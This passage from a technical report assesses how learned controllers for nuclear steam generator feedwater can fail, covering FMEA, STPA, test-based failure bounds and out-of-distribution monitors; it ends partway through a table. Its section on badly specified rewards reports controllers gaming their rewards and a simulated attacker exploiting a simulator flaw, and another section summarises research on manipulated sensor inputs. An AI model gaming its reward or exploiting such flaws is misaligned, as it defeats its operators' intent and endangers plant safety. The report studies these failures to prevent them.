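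Controllers differ in their sensitivity to noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) tested several on a simulated process that initially moves the wrong way, much like steam generator level, adding a sudden disturbance after 15 seconds and measurement noise after 20. Every controller remained stable. The one trained with TD3 returned to within 2% of its target in 3.5 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for a conventional controller. Once the noise began, it also kept the output steadier than any other controller did, including another learned one. An owner therefore has to test the particular controller and cannot rely on results for learned controllers in general.

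### Slow bias and lost margin

A PID controller's integral term removes lasting errors. A neural network that only converts readings into commands has no such term unless its designers add one, so a slightly wrong command can leave the level it controls permanently off its setpoint.

Durkin and colleagues observed this in a simulated chemical reactor that makes polymers. They trained controllers on records from conventional controllers with many tunings. The learned controllers settled away from the setpoint and performed worse close to it. Adding a second network to correct their commands allowed them to outperform conventional control in the study's tests.

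Suppose a feedwater controller holds the level at 42% when the setpoint is 44%. Both sensors correctly read 42%, so no check fails. The margin above the 21% trip has shrunk from 23 points to 21. If a later fault makes the level fall by 0.1 points a second, the operators have 20 seconds less to respond. They could spot this offset by comparing the level with its setpoint, but a bias in a quantity that has no setpoint, such as how often a pump starts, would be harder to spot.

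Bias can also grow as the plant ages. Adelard warns that learned systems are more susceptible than conventional software to gradual changes in their inputs, including those caused by deteriorating sensors.

Designers can add an integral term outside the network. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) did this for a fusion machine that confines hot gas with magnetic fields, and the term improved the learned controller's accuracy in simulation. On the real machine, the controller stayed stable in more than ten experiments and usually held the gas within a centimetre of its intended height. Each experiment was brief, so these results provide little evidence about drift over months.

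### Badly specified rewards

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two ways reinforcement learning can earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The reward may measure the wrong thing, or the simulator may contain a flaw that training can exploit.

The simple feedwater reward described earlier has a weakness of the first type. It penalises a 10-point error equally in either direction, although the normal level is 23 points above the low trip and 34 points below the high one. It therefore does not train the controller to prefer errors on the high side, where the margin is larger.

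In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues compared four rewards on a simple simulated plant. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) used learning to adjust either the gains of a PID controller or the settings of a predictive controller. One reward paid the controller for each reduction in squared error:

r = κ · (previous error² − present error²)

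where κ sets the size of the reward. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel:

total = κ · (first error² − last error²)

With this reward, a run that swings widely before settling therefore scores the same as a smooth one, apart from the effects of penalties on the commands, a bonus for final accuracy and the lower weight given to later rewards. These controllers learned quickly but handled noise and delay less well. A reward that also included the accumulated error gave the most stable results.

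The Darmstadt controller shows how maximizing a reward can sacrifice something the owner values. In simulation, it ran the heat and power units for an average of 4.4 hours at a time, compared with 15.6 hours under the written rules, so it started them about three and a half times as often for the same running time. The manufacturer's minimum is three hours, so the controller broke no limit, and it still earned the higher total reward. In the real factory, the difference almost disappeared.

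*Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulated attacker that was trained to disturb a power grid and in one case exploited a numerical instability in the simulation. A controller that exploits such a flaw can get an excellent score in its simulator tests and then perform badly in the plant.

A badly specified reward affects a controller from its first day. Hardware checks cannot reveal the error, because the computer carries out the learned commands correctly. The only signs may be a strange operating pattern or poor performance on something the reward left out.

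### Sensor faults and manipulated data

A learned controller may use dozens of measurements, and an engineer cannot easily predict how an error in one will affect the command. Slow drift can escape the sensor checks, as in Brookhaven's study.

A satellite simulation suggests that a learned controller may also tolerate drift less well than random noise. In *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025), the controller coped with random gyroscope noise of 0.1 degrees a second, but it worked with drift only after the researchers reduced the drift setting to 0.0001. These figures are not directly comparable because drift accumulates while random noise tends to average out. This accumulation also makes drift dangerous in a plant, because the error keeps growing while every reading looks reasonable.

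Conventional controllers have this problem too. Garcés and colleagues tested their controllers with noise, drift, delayed messages and frozen readings, and the learned ones did better than some conventional alternatives. The predictive controller with learned settings had the smallest deviations during disturbances. In these tests, learning only adjusted a conventional controller within fixed bounds, so the results may not apply to a network that drives the valve directly.

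Someone could also alter the data deliberately. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that small changes to the inputs of a learned energy controller could have large effects and be hard to detect. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) calls learned voltage controllers highly vulnerable to cyberattacks and measurement errors, and proposes training them on altered data. Both papers concern electricity networks, not plant controls. An attacker would need access to the plant's data, but could then cause harm without sending any reading out of range.

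### Late commands

A correct command can become wrong before it reaches the valve if conditions change after the controller calculates it. The delay may come from a slow calculation, a busy network or a distant computer. If the level is falling by one point a second, a command that arrives five seconds late is based on a level five points higher than the real one.

Delay also makes a loop more likely to oscillate. It adds a phase lag, a measure of how far the correction falls behind the swing it is meant to correct:

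phase lag = 360° × delay / period of the swing

A five-second delay adds 30° of phase lag to a swing that repeats every 60 seconds. Engineers often tune a loop with a phase margin of about 45°, so this delay would use up two thirds of it. The level would overshoot and take longer to settle. A watchdog would not detect the delay as long as the heartbeat continued.

An experiment on a real fusion machine provides indirect support. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) reports that a learned controller tracked its targets noticeably better in simulation than in the experiment. The simulator had no delays in the equipment that carried out the commands, and it used smoother measurements. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed. The delay was also in the equipment rather than the controller, although a delay anywhere in the loop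 has a similar effect.

### Conflicts with other control loops

In the Westinghouse design, a separate loop adjusts the feed pumps' speed to suit the valve position. If a learned controller takes over the valve and reacts more slowly than the old one, the two loops could together make the flow rise and fall. The controller opens the valve, the pumps speed up, and the flow rises too far. The controller then closes the valve, and the pumps slow down. Each loop would still be following its own rules, and checks on individual signals would find nothing wrong.

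Training can prevent this only if the simulator includes the other loop. Lademann and colleagues point out that manufacturers often do not provide details of their local controllers.

A different conflict can stay hidden for months. Suppose a learned controller adds a correction to a PID controller's command that is always 5 points too high. The PID controller's integral term gradually lowers its own command by 5 points, so the valve position and water level look normal. When someone disconnects the learned controller, the valve suddenly closes by 5 points, and the PID controller has to correct the error again when the plant may already be in trouble.

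These examples follow from how feedback loops work, but none of the experiments described here isolated such a conflict in a plant with a learned controller.

### Changed behaviour after retraining

Engineers can usually work out which functions a one-line change to conventional software affects. But retraining a neural network adjusts parameters throughout it. As Adelard explains, this can change the response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the fault that prompted the retraining. Retraining can remove old errors and introduce new ones at the same time.

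Lee and colleagues provide an example. Their original model had learned to change reactor power from one set of starting rod positions. They trained another version on the same number of examples, half of them with the starting positions of the two rod banks swapped. They then tested both versions from the original positions:

| Result from the original starting positions | Original version | Version trained on both |
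|---|---|---|
| Within 1% of target power | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| Within 5% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Within 10% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The new version could handle swapped positions, which the original had never trained on, and finished within 5% of the target in 90.3% of those runs. But it was much less precise than the original in the familiar situation, where its largest error rose to 10.5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss of precision to training one model for two situations. The new version also had only half as many examples of the familiar situation.

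An owner who checked only the 5% result would conclude that the new version was better in every way. After installation, the computers, sensors and heartbeat would look the same as before, and the difference would appear only when the plant needed a small, precise change in power.

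## Assessing failures before installation

Engineers usually assess a control system by listing how each part can fail and working out what follows. This works poorly for a neural network, because nobody can trace a wrong command to a faulty part inside it or list the inputs that will cause wrong commands. An owner can avoid this problem by assessing the effects of wrong commands, whatever their cause. For example, a feedwater valve can only be closed, open or somewhere in between, so the owner can use a plant simulator to see what happens when it is in the wrong position.

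### A five-step assessment

A plant engineer could work through these steps:

1. Define what the controller does and the worst credible effects of its failure.
2. List the wrong outputs it could give: too high, too low, stuck, oscillating, late, and plausible but wrong.
3. Assume that it can give any output within the physical limits of the equipment, and simulate the plant's response.
4. Repeat the simulations with sensor and equipment faults added.
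5. Decide which failures the plant can tolerate, which ones a monitor or an operator must detect, and which ones the design must prevent from reaching the equipment.

At worst, too little feedwater causes a reactor trip with main feedwater lost, and too much floods the steam lines or overcools the reactor. The definition also has to cover startup, power changes and the minutes after a trip, as events at Rancho Seco showed.

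The list in step 2 condenses a longer one in the NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls*. NRC staff compared eleven sets of digital failure modes and merged them into nine: no output, unwanted output, wrong value, wrong time, wrong duration, intermittent output, flutter, interference with another system, and arbitrary behaviour in a distributed system. They warned that a particular system might fail in other ways. A plausible but wrong command falls under the NRC's "wrong value", but it needs a separate entry for a learned controller because ordinary checks miss it. Interference needs a separate review of the controller's network connections, as Browns Ferry 3 showed.

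Step 3 is deliberately pessimistic. A trained network might never close the valve at full power, but nobody can establish that by inspecting the network. The assumption also has a precedent in NRC guidance on safety analysis reports, under which applicants should show that protection systems can cope with all failure modes of the control systems, including gross ones.

Starting from the output also saves work later. The simulated results depend on the valve and the plant, so they stay valid when the owner retrains the network, as long as its connections and limits don't change.

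### A worked example

A very simple model is enough to show the method:

change in level per second = 0.01 × (feedwater flow − steam flow)

The flows are percentages of full flow, and the level is in percentage points. The factor of 0.01 is illustrative and means that a complete loss of feedwater at full power lowers the level by one point a second. The model leaves out shrink and swell, which a real assessment would have to include.

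The level starts at 44%, an alarm sounds at 34%, the reactor trips at 21%, and the turbine trips and feedwater shuts off at 78%.

| Wrong output | Simulated case | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Valve closes fully at full power | Alarm after 10 s, reactor trip after 23 s | Prevent |
| Too high | Valve opens until the flow reaches 120% | Turbine trip after 170 s | Detect |
| Too high after a reactor trip | Steam flow drops to 5% but feedwater stays at 100% | Level reaches 78% after 36 s | Prevent |
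| Stuck | Valve freezes while steam demand rises by 5 points a minute | Alarm after 155 s, reactor trip after 235 s | Detect |
| Oscillating quickly | Flow swings by 10 points either way once a minute | Level swings by 1 point either way, and the valve wears | Detect within days |
| Oscillating slowly | Flow swings by 10 points either way every 10 minutes | Level swings between about 34.5% and 53.5% | Detect within minutes |
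| Late | Each command arrives after a delay, which the engineer gradually increases | Past a certain delay, the level starts to oscillate | Detect delays well short of that point |
| Plausible but wrong | Flow stays 5 points too low | Alarm after 200 s, reactor trip after 460 s | Detect |
| Slightly wrong | Level settles at 42% | 2 points less margin above the reactor trip | Tolerate |

The decisions depend mainly on time. Detection is good enough if

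time to detect + time to switch to the fallback + time for the fallback to stop the change < time to harm

When the valve sticks, the operators have 80 seconds between the alarm and the trip. That may be enough, but an automatic monitor would leave more room for error. When the valve closes fully, they have only 13 seconds.

Prevention also makes sense for commands that the controller never needs to give. For example, it never needs to close the valve completely at full power, so a limit that blocks this command has no drawback. After a reactor trip, the plant should cut the feedwater flow whatever the learned controller commands.

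The two oscillations involve the same valve movement, but one is a maintenance problem and the other almost sets off the alarm. Tests with fixed outputs therefore miss some failures. Engineers cannot try every possible sequence of commands, but they can use an optimiser to search the simulator for the most harmful sequence within the valve's limits, including sequences that interact with swell or with the pump-speed control loop.

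### Adding other faults

A failure that looks tolerable alone may not be tolerable when something else fails. Suppose one of the two feed pumps stops and the feedwater flow drops to 60%. The plant automatically reduces the turbine's power, but steam flow stays at 100% for the 45 seconds this takes. The level falls by

0.01 × 40 × 45 = 18 points

The reactor keeps running when the level falls from the normal 44% to 26%, or from 42% to 24%. But if the learned controller has let the level settle at 38%, it falls to 20% and the reactor trips. The plant can therefore tolerate a bias of up to 5 points, and something has to detect a larger one. The existing alarm would not, because it sounds only when the level drops to 34%.

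The most important combinations are those in which one fault both causes a bad command and disables the remedy. At Rancho Seco, the automatic controls and the operators' remote controls relied on the same power. A level sensor that reads too high can cause the controller to issue a bad command and also weaken the low-level trip. The list of equipment that can fail should therefore include the monitors and the fallback.

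Brookhaven found that the order of two failures can change the result, so each pair needs testing in both orders. With the nine cases in the table, ten other faults and three power levels, that makes

9 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 540 simulations

Brookhaven had to try almost 129,000 pairs of failures in its component-by-component study. The engineer can try fewer cases here because they no longer have to work out what went wrong inside the controller.

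### FMEA and STPA

The hardware around a learned controller still needs a component-by-component failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), like the one Brookhaven did. US rules require applicants with Babcock & Wilcox plants, the type built at Rancho Seco, to do an FMEA of the integrated control system, including its input and output signals.

Software is harder to analyse this way because it does not wear out or break. Problems arise when it carries out instructions that are wrong for the situation. To find out whether FMEA could be extended to software, NRC staff interviewed experts from fields such as aerospace and car manufacturing and reviewed more than 150 documents. They found six distinct methods, all adapted from hardware analysis, and concluded that there was no sound technical basis for requiring applicants to use any of them.

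That conclusion was about safety systems, and software FMEA can still be useful. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used it on a small, critical piece of software and found a defect that testing and formal verification could not find. The institute did not claim that the method would work on larger systems. Neural networks are poorly suited to it because even two connected layers of 64 neurons have 4,096 adjustable numbers between them (64 × 64), none of which has its own failure mode.

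FMEA can also miss harm that occurs when every part is working. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the US power industry, began studying other methods because digital systems in plants were behaving unexpectedly even after extensive FMEAs.

One alternative is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which treats accidents as problems of control. Kim and Lundteigen describe its main aim as identifying unsafe control actions and deriving safety constraints from them. The analyst first names the hazards and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the plant, and what information comes back. The next step is to ask when each command would be unsafe. For a command to the feedwater valve, there are four possibilities:

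- The controller does not give a command that the plant needs. Steam demand rises, for example, and the valve stays where it is.
- It gives a command that does harm, such as opening the valve after a reactor trip.
- It gives the right command at the wrong time, such as cutting the flow during swell.
- It stops too soon or continues too long, for example by holding the valve open after the level has recovered.

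The analyst then works out what could cause each unsafe command. A controller could cut the flow during swell even if nothing has broken, because its training simulator modelled swell badly or its training records contained few large increases in demand. The resulting constraint might be that the controller must not cut feedwater in the first minute after a sharp rise in steam flow. Engineers can test the network against that constraint and enforce it with a separate limit.

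STPA can also include people. At ENEOS, an STPA diagram would have shown the manager's permission to stop the AI as part of the control path, and the analyst would have asked what happens if nobody answers the phone.

STPA does not produce probabilities, depends on the analysts' diagram being complete, and cannot show whether a particular neural network will ever give an unsafe command. An owner therefore needs FMEA for the hardware, STPA for the interactions, and simulation to find out what the plant does.

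EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, have combined STPA with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Sandia cites main feedwater controllers as an example of digital equipment that controls the plant in new ways and may also fail in new ways.

Process plants often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guidewords to each flow or signal. Adelard suggests applying guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other" to the data passing between a system's components. The Finnish research centre VTT reviewed HAZOP along with FMEA, fault trees and STPA for nuclear control systems. The NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* covers the review of an applicant's hazard analysis.

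### Three ways to justify an AI component

In March 2026, Adelard completed two reports for ONR on how an owner could justify using AI in a nuclear plant. It considers it infeasible at present to show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on the system around the component, and Adelard identifies three claims that an owner could make:

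- The system can tolerate the AI's failure, because even a wrong output does not cause a hazard.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people will prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but it prevents or reduces more serious ones, so the overall risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This is the standard that British nuclear operators have to meet.

An owner can use different claims for different hazards. To make the first claim for feedwater, the owner could let the network adjust the PID controller's command by at most 5 points of flow in either direction. In the simple model, a sudden 5-point error moves the level by 3 points in a minute if nothing corrects it, and the PID controller would normally start correcting it before then. Engineers could simulate the whole range of adjustments at every power level.

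Adelard thinks this kind of demonstration is probably feasible only for simple outputs or physically constrained systems. It also points out that a random number generator with safe limits would pass the same test. The owner therefore still has to show that the learned controller is better than a conventional one.

The second claim covers the failures marked "detect" and "prevent" in the worked example. Adelard expects a conventional backup will often be unavailable, because owners tend to use AI for jobs that conventional software cannot do. Feedwater control is an exception, since a PID controller can take over the whole task.

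The same fact makes the third claim hard to support. If a conventional controller already does the job adequately, a learned one has to reduce risk by enough to outweigh the new hazards it brings. Fewer reactor trips would count as a safety benefit, though better efficiency would not. Nobody has yet shown that a learned feedwater controller causes fewer trips at a nuclear plant.

### Rating risk by impact and detectability

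The second report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates risk by how a failure affects safety functions and whether anyone can detect it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if conventional monitors can easily catch it or a person would soon notice it. Undetectable failures include plausible but wrong outputs, which may go unnoticed until they affect other parts of the plant.

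The "low" rating for undetectable failures with no impact on safety functions is easy to misuse. Suppose a learned feedwater controller gives two commands a year that would trip the reactor if nothing intervened. The reactor trips once in ten years if monitors catch 95% of these commands in time, and twice a year if they catch none. If the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands, an unprotected event occurs every 10,000 years in the first case and every 500 years in the second. A plant owner who put this controller in the first column would rate the risk "low" in both cases.

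Adelard warns that a non-safety system that fails often may increase risk by putting stress on operators and other plant systems. It left the frequency of failures out of the table because it is hard to estimate for AI, especially for out-of-distribution inputs. It also says that anyone who claims an AI system has no impact on safety functions needs a tangible argument that the system does not interfere with them.

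A controller that repeatedly trips the reactor could not meet that condition, even if it is non-safety-related in the American sense. A learned controller that directly controls the feedwater valve should therefore start in the "minor impact" column, where undetectable failures are a medium risk. The owner could move it to the first column after showing that its failures rarely reach the protection system.

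Adelard also rates risk by how much the AI can do without a person. Systems that inform or advise rank low, those with limited control rank medium, and fully autonomous ones rank high. A network that moves a single valve has limited control, which again suggests a medium rating. Adelard recommends developing and testing assurance methods on systems up to this level before attempting full autonomy.

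### Grading by failure significance and autonomy

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC had earlier combined similar measures in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which divides AI systems into four regions according to how significant a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The paper sets no requirements and is not official guidance.

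A system that recommends efficient setpoints is in the least demanding region, because an operator can check each recommendation and a mistake has little effect on safety. If the same system starts changing the setpoints itself, it becomes more autonomous and people have less time to correct it.

When a failure could significantly affect safety, the assessment depends mainly on whether someone can check the AI's output in time. An engineer can spend weeks checking an AI-generated design for a safety system, but nobody can check every valve command from an AI controller that acts ten times a second. In that case, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the damage.

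The three regulators give AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as an example of this most demanding region. A learned feedwater controller could therefore fall in either of the two high-autonomy regions, depending on what happens when it fails. The simulations in the five-step assessment provide the evidence for choosing between them.

CNSC, ONR and the NRC also describe how a system with no safety role can affect safety. In their example, an AI system that never sends commands to equipment analyses the turbine's maintenance records and decides which tasks the plant can cut back. If it cuts too much maintenance, the turbine trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the reactor's safety systems face more demands.

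They advise designers to use the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse its failures more fully. This is another reason to compare a learned feedwater controller with the best conventional one.

### What failure-free testing can prove

According to the regulators' paper, there is currently no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component within a system will fail, and most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of safety.

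In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) is more optimistic about small controllers. He describes a learned controller in the chemical industry that regulates the level in a tank where a PID controller could not be used. To judge such a controller, he asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. He argues that if the controller has limited inputs and outputs, confinement and testing can answer the first two questions, while backup safety systems deal with the consequences.

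Testing can still put an upper bound on the failure probability, in the same way as years of failure-free operation. If each run independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In the Framatome study, three of the four networks completed 1,000 runs of 48 hours within the constraint when they supplied first guesses to the optimiser. For each of these combinations, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3% a run. A year of continuous use contains 8,760/48 = 182.5 such periods, so the bound is

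182.5 × 0.003 ≈ 0.55 failures a year

or about one every 22 months. The true rate could be far lower, but 1,000 clean runs cannot show that.

| Clean 48-hour runs | Simulated time | Upper bound per run | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 days | 3% | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 years | 0.3% | 0.55 |
| 5,500 | 30 years | 0.055% | 0.1 |
| 55,000 | 300 years | 0.0055% | 0.01 |

The 30 failure-free years needed to support ONR's benchmark amount to about 5,500 runs without a failure. These would take little computing time. A network working alone in the Framatome study needed about 20 seconds for each run, so one computer could finish all 5,500 in about 31 hours.

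The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n if one run fails and 6.3/n if two fail. Developers who retrain the network to correct a failure have to start counting again from zero, because the new version may fail somewhere else. They also need new test scenarios, since the network has learned from the old ones.

### Rare events and imperfect simulators

Ordinary test runs contain few upsets. Suppose that 1% of the runs include the loss of a feed pump. A set of 1,000 clean runs then contains only about ten pump failures, and for ten runs the upper bound is 26%. If the plant loses a pump once every two years, the controller could still turn that event into

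0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13 reactor trips a year

which already exceeds one in ten years. After 1,000 clean runs that all include a pump failure, the bound drops to 0.0015 trips a year. Engineers therefore learn much more by testing each important upset separately and weighting the results by how often it happens.

Testing a few extreme cases does not show that the controller behaves well between them. Adelard explains that this approach works for much conventional software because its behaviour between tested values is predictable. A neural network can fail far from any obvious boundary. Its failures are repeatable in principle, since a fixed network gives the same output for the same input, but nobody knows which inputs cause them. Adelard therefore finds it more practical to treat the failures as random, which the 3/n formula also assumes.

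Limiting the number of inputs makes testing more informative. If an engineer divides each input into 20 ranges, three inputs give 8,000 combinations, which a simulator can cover, but thirty inputs give about 10³⁹, which is too many to test. This supports Bye's argument for confinement, although the controller's behaviour may also depend on the order in which readings arrive.

The upper bound from simulation applies to the real plant only if the simulator and the test scenarios are representative. The Darmstadt controller's savings in simulation did not carry over to the real factory, and simulating more days would have made the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Test data from the same source as the training data have a similar weakness, because anything missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

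Engineers can reduce this problem by varying the simulator's assumptions about valve wear, swell and delays, and by repeating the tests on a simulator that the developers did not use for training. Neither step can reveal problems caused by an effect that both simulators leave out, so claims of very low failure rates are hard to support. Bye says that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. If that means one failure in a million 48-hour runs, demonstrating it would take three million runs without a failure, or more than 16,000 simulated years. No simulator is known to match a plant closely enough to support such a claim.

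An owner who only wants to know whether the controller would pay for itself needs less evidence. In the earlier example, one extra 48-hour outage cancelled about five and a half years of gains. To show with 95% confidence that the controller would cause fewer than one such outage in that time, the owner would need about 3,000 clean runs on a representative simulator.

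## Monitors that detect misbehaviour

In the feedwater assessment, most wrong commands take minutes to cause a trip, so a monitor has time to detect them. Adelard sorts the monitors for an AI system into three kinds:

- Environment monitors check whether the inputs are within the conditions that the AI can handle.
- Health monitors check the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty.
- Behaviour monitors check the outputs against limits or rules that engineers know to be safe.

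A plant needs more than one kind of monitor, because a learned controller can give a bad command in familiar conditions and with no sign of uncertainty. All three kinds detect more than the heartbeat watchdog, which only detects a computer that has stopped.

### Environment monitors

The simplest environment monitor tests whether conditions are within a written operating envelope. Engineers might let a learned feedwater controller act only above 15% power, with both feed pumps running and every sensor valid. Such limits are easy to check. Adelard suggests choosing a narrower envelope than the AI could handle if that makes monitoring easier, but warns that a very narrow one gives up much of the benefit of using AI.

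Separate limits on each reading miss unusual combinations, such as a high steam flow with a low feedwater flow. One way to detect these is to measure how far the present readings are from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of current readings and μ is the list of their averages in the training data. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and which readings rise and fall together. For a single reading, D is the number of standard deviations between that reading and its average.

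Suppose steam flow and feedwater flow both averaged 80% in the training data, with a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.99. For two readings that are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

| Steam flow | Feedwater flow | Distance D |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 95% | 60% | 16.5 |

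The last row shows the two flows when a feed pump stops. Each is within 1.4 standard deviations of its average, but they almost never differ this much.

To set the alarm threshold, engineers usually calculate D for a large set of normal readings and choose a high percentile. With the 99th percentile, 1% of normal readings cause a false alarm. If the two flows follow a bell curve, that threshold is about 3.0.

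The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form a single oval cloud. If all the records came from 20% and 100% power, the average could be 60%, and the monitor would rate 60% power as very close to the training data even though the controller was never trained at that level. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples avoids this problem.

Distance-based monitors can also be hard to use with many inputs. In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) used a neural network to compress 16,000 numbers describing a simulated particle beam into three, then used those three to calculate the beam's distance from the training data. Familiar beams mostly scored between 2 and 4. When they moved a magnet far from its training position, the score rose to between 5 and 6. They proposed switching to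 a conventional control method when the score exceeds a threshold, and noted that a higher threshold could delay the switch.

Environment monitors need to look for slow changes as well as sudden ones, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends. A feedwater monitor could check every second for events such as the loss of a pump, and compare each week's average readings with the training data to detect fouling or sensor drift.

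Environment monitors cannot detect a bad command in familiar conditions. The networks in the Framatome study broke the constraint without any out-of-distribution inputs, so an environment monitor would probably have missed many of those failures.

### Tests on plant data

In recent tests, these methods detected large upsets well but were less reliable for small drifts and changed operating conditions. In *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) tested the Mahalanobis distance on simulated data with 96 plant readings and 17 types of accident. They trained it on 200 normal samples and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. It flagged 96.6% of the accident samples, while checking each reading separately flagged 89.5%.

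Load rejection, a sudden loss of electrical demand, was the hardest accident to detect, with 70.6% of samples flagged. In the plotted example, the distance began near the threshold and took more than an hour to rise clearly above it, because the plant's controls had partly compensated for the upset. That delay is acceptable only if the feedwater controller is controlling the upset adequately.

One of the 102 normal samples raised a false alarm, a rate of 0.98%. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 5.3%. The normal data also came from a single record of about 50 minutes, which the researchers split at random for training and testing. When they instead trained on the first part and tested on the last, false alarms rose above 30%. They rejected this second test as an estimate of the false-alarm rate because conditions had changed during the record. But a plant always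 applies a threshold from past data to future readings, so owners could see a similar rise when conditions change.

Ohemeng and Sheldon then added slow, random drift to ten normal readings. When they limited the drift to half a standard deviation, the monitor flagged 1.5% of the samples, barely more than its false-alarm rate. It flagged 93% only when they raised the limit to five standard deviations. A different method, which checks whether readings fit the main patterns in the training data, flagged 37% at the lower limit, although it had detected fewer of the accident samples.

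Ifeanyi and Coble, in *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, used real data from Hope Creek, a boiling water reactor in New Jersey, to detect clogged pump screens in the non-safety-related system that cools the turbine's condenser. Three detectors worked well when the training and test data came from the same year. When the researchers trained them on data from 2014 and tested them on data from 2018, only one still worked, and only after they had adjusted its threshold. There were just 11 examples of clogging across the two years, so the study is limited evidence that one detector is better, but stronger evidence that a threshold can become outdated.

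Changing the operating mode can have the same effect. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one mode of a simulated chemical plant may not work in another. In *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, Yun, Jiang and colleagues expect current detectors to work best at stable full power, where nuclear plants have plenty of data. But a feedwater controller is more likely to need intervention during startup or a power change.

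Unfamiliar inputs also differ from wrong outputs, as Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*. They trained a neural network to imitate a slower simulator of severe reactor accidents. They then calculated the average Mahalanobis distance of the network's predictions from the training data, and accepted only predictions below a strict threshold.

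| Result in 550 test accidents | Without the check | Predictions that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions used | 100% | About 37% |
| Worse than simply predicting each quantity's average | 3.3% | 0% |
| Failed an engineering check on core temperature | 21.3% | About 9% |

The check removed the worst predictions, but it also sent nearly two thirds of the cases back to the slow simulator. About one in 11 of the accepted predictions still had a significant temperature error. In one accepted case, the predicted steam generator level drifted below the simulator's level after about 40 hours. Jeong and colleagues describe the distance as a diagnostic aid, not a safety gate.

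### The dispute over out-of-distribution detection

Adelard concludes that "monitors should not be heavily relied upon to detect out-of-distribution errors". The monitor depends on the training data, so it has many of the same weaknesses as the controller. All the methods also assume that the training data have the same distribution as the data the plant will produce. Adelard recommends making the AI itself more robust and using the hazard analysis to explore what happens when an unfamiliar input goes undetected.

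Supporters of these methods reply that an owner can control the false-alarm rate and explain the alarms. Ohemeng and Sheldon point out that the Mahalanobis distance is a simple formula with a clear statistical meaning and needs no examples of accidents for training.

Aseeri (2026), in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, goes further and offers a statistical guarantee, using a technique called conformal prediction. In its basic form, engineers calculate an unfamiliarity score for m familiar runs that they did not use for training, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

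k = (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With 199 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 190th score. A new familiar run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. Aseeri scores each run by its most unfamiliar moment, so the limit covers the whole run and not just one check. A stricter limit needs more data: at least 99 runs for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%.

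The guarantee requires new runs of familiar kinds to be statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones, which is close to the assumption that Adelard questions. Worn valves or a new operating pattern can make the runs differ. The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not the number of unfamiliar events the monitor misses. Aseeri tested detection of unfamiliar events separately by withholding whole families of accidents from training. According to Ohemeng and Sheldon's summary, the method scored 0.884 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.820 for the Mahalanobis distance.

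The guarantee therefore helps an owner choose a threshold, but it doesn't resolve Adelard's main objection. An out-of-distribution detector is useful as an extra warning, provided the plant can tolerate the cases the detector misses.

### Health monitors

One common health monitor compares several models. Engineers train, say, five networks for the same task, each from a different random starting point, and give them all the same readings. One network controls the valve, and the monitor measures how much the five commands differ:

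| Situation | Five valve commands | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady full power | 59%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 61% | 0.7 points |
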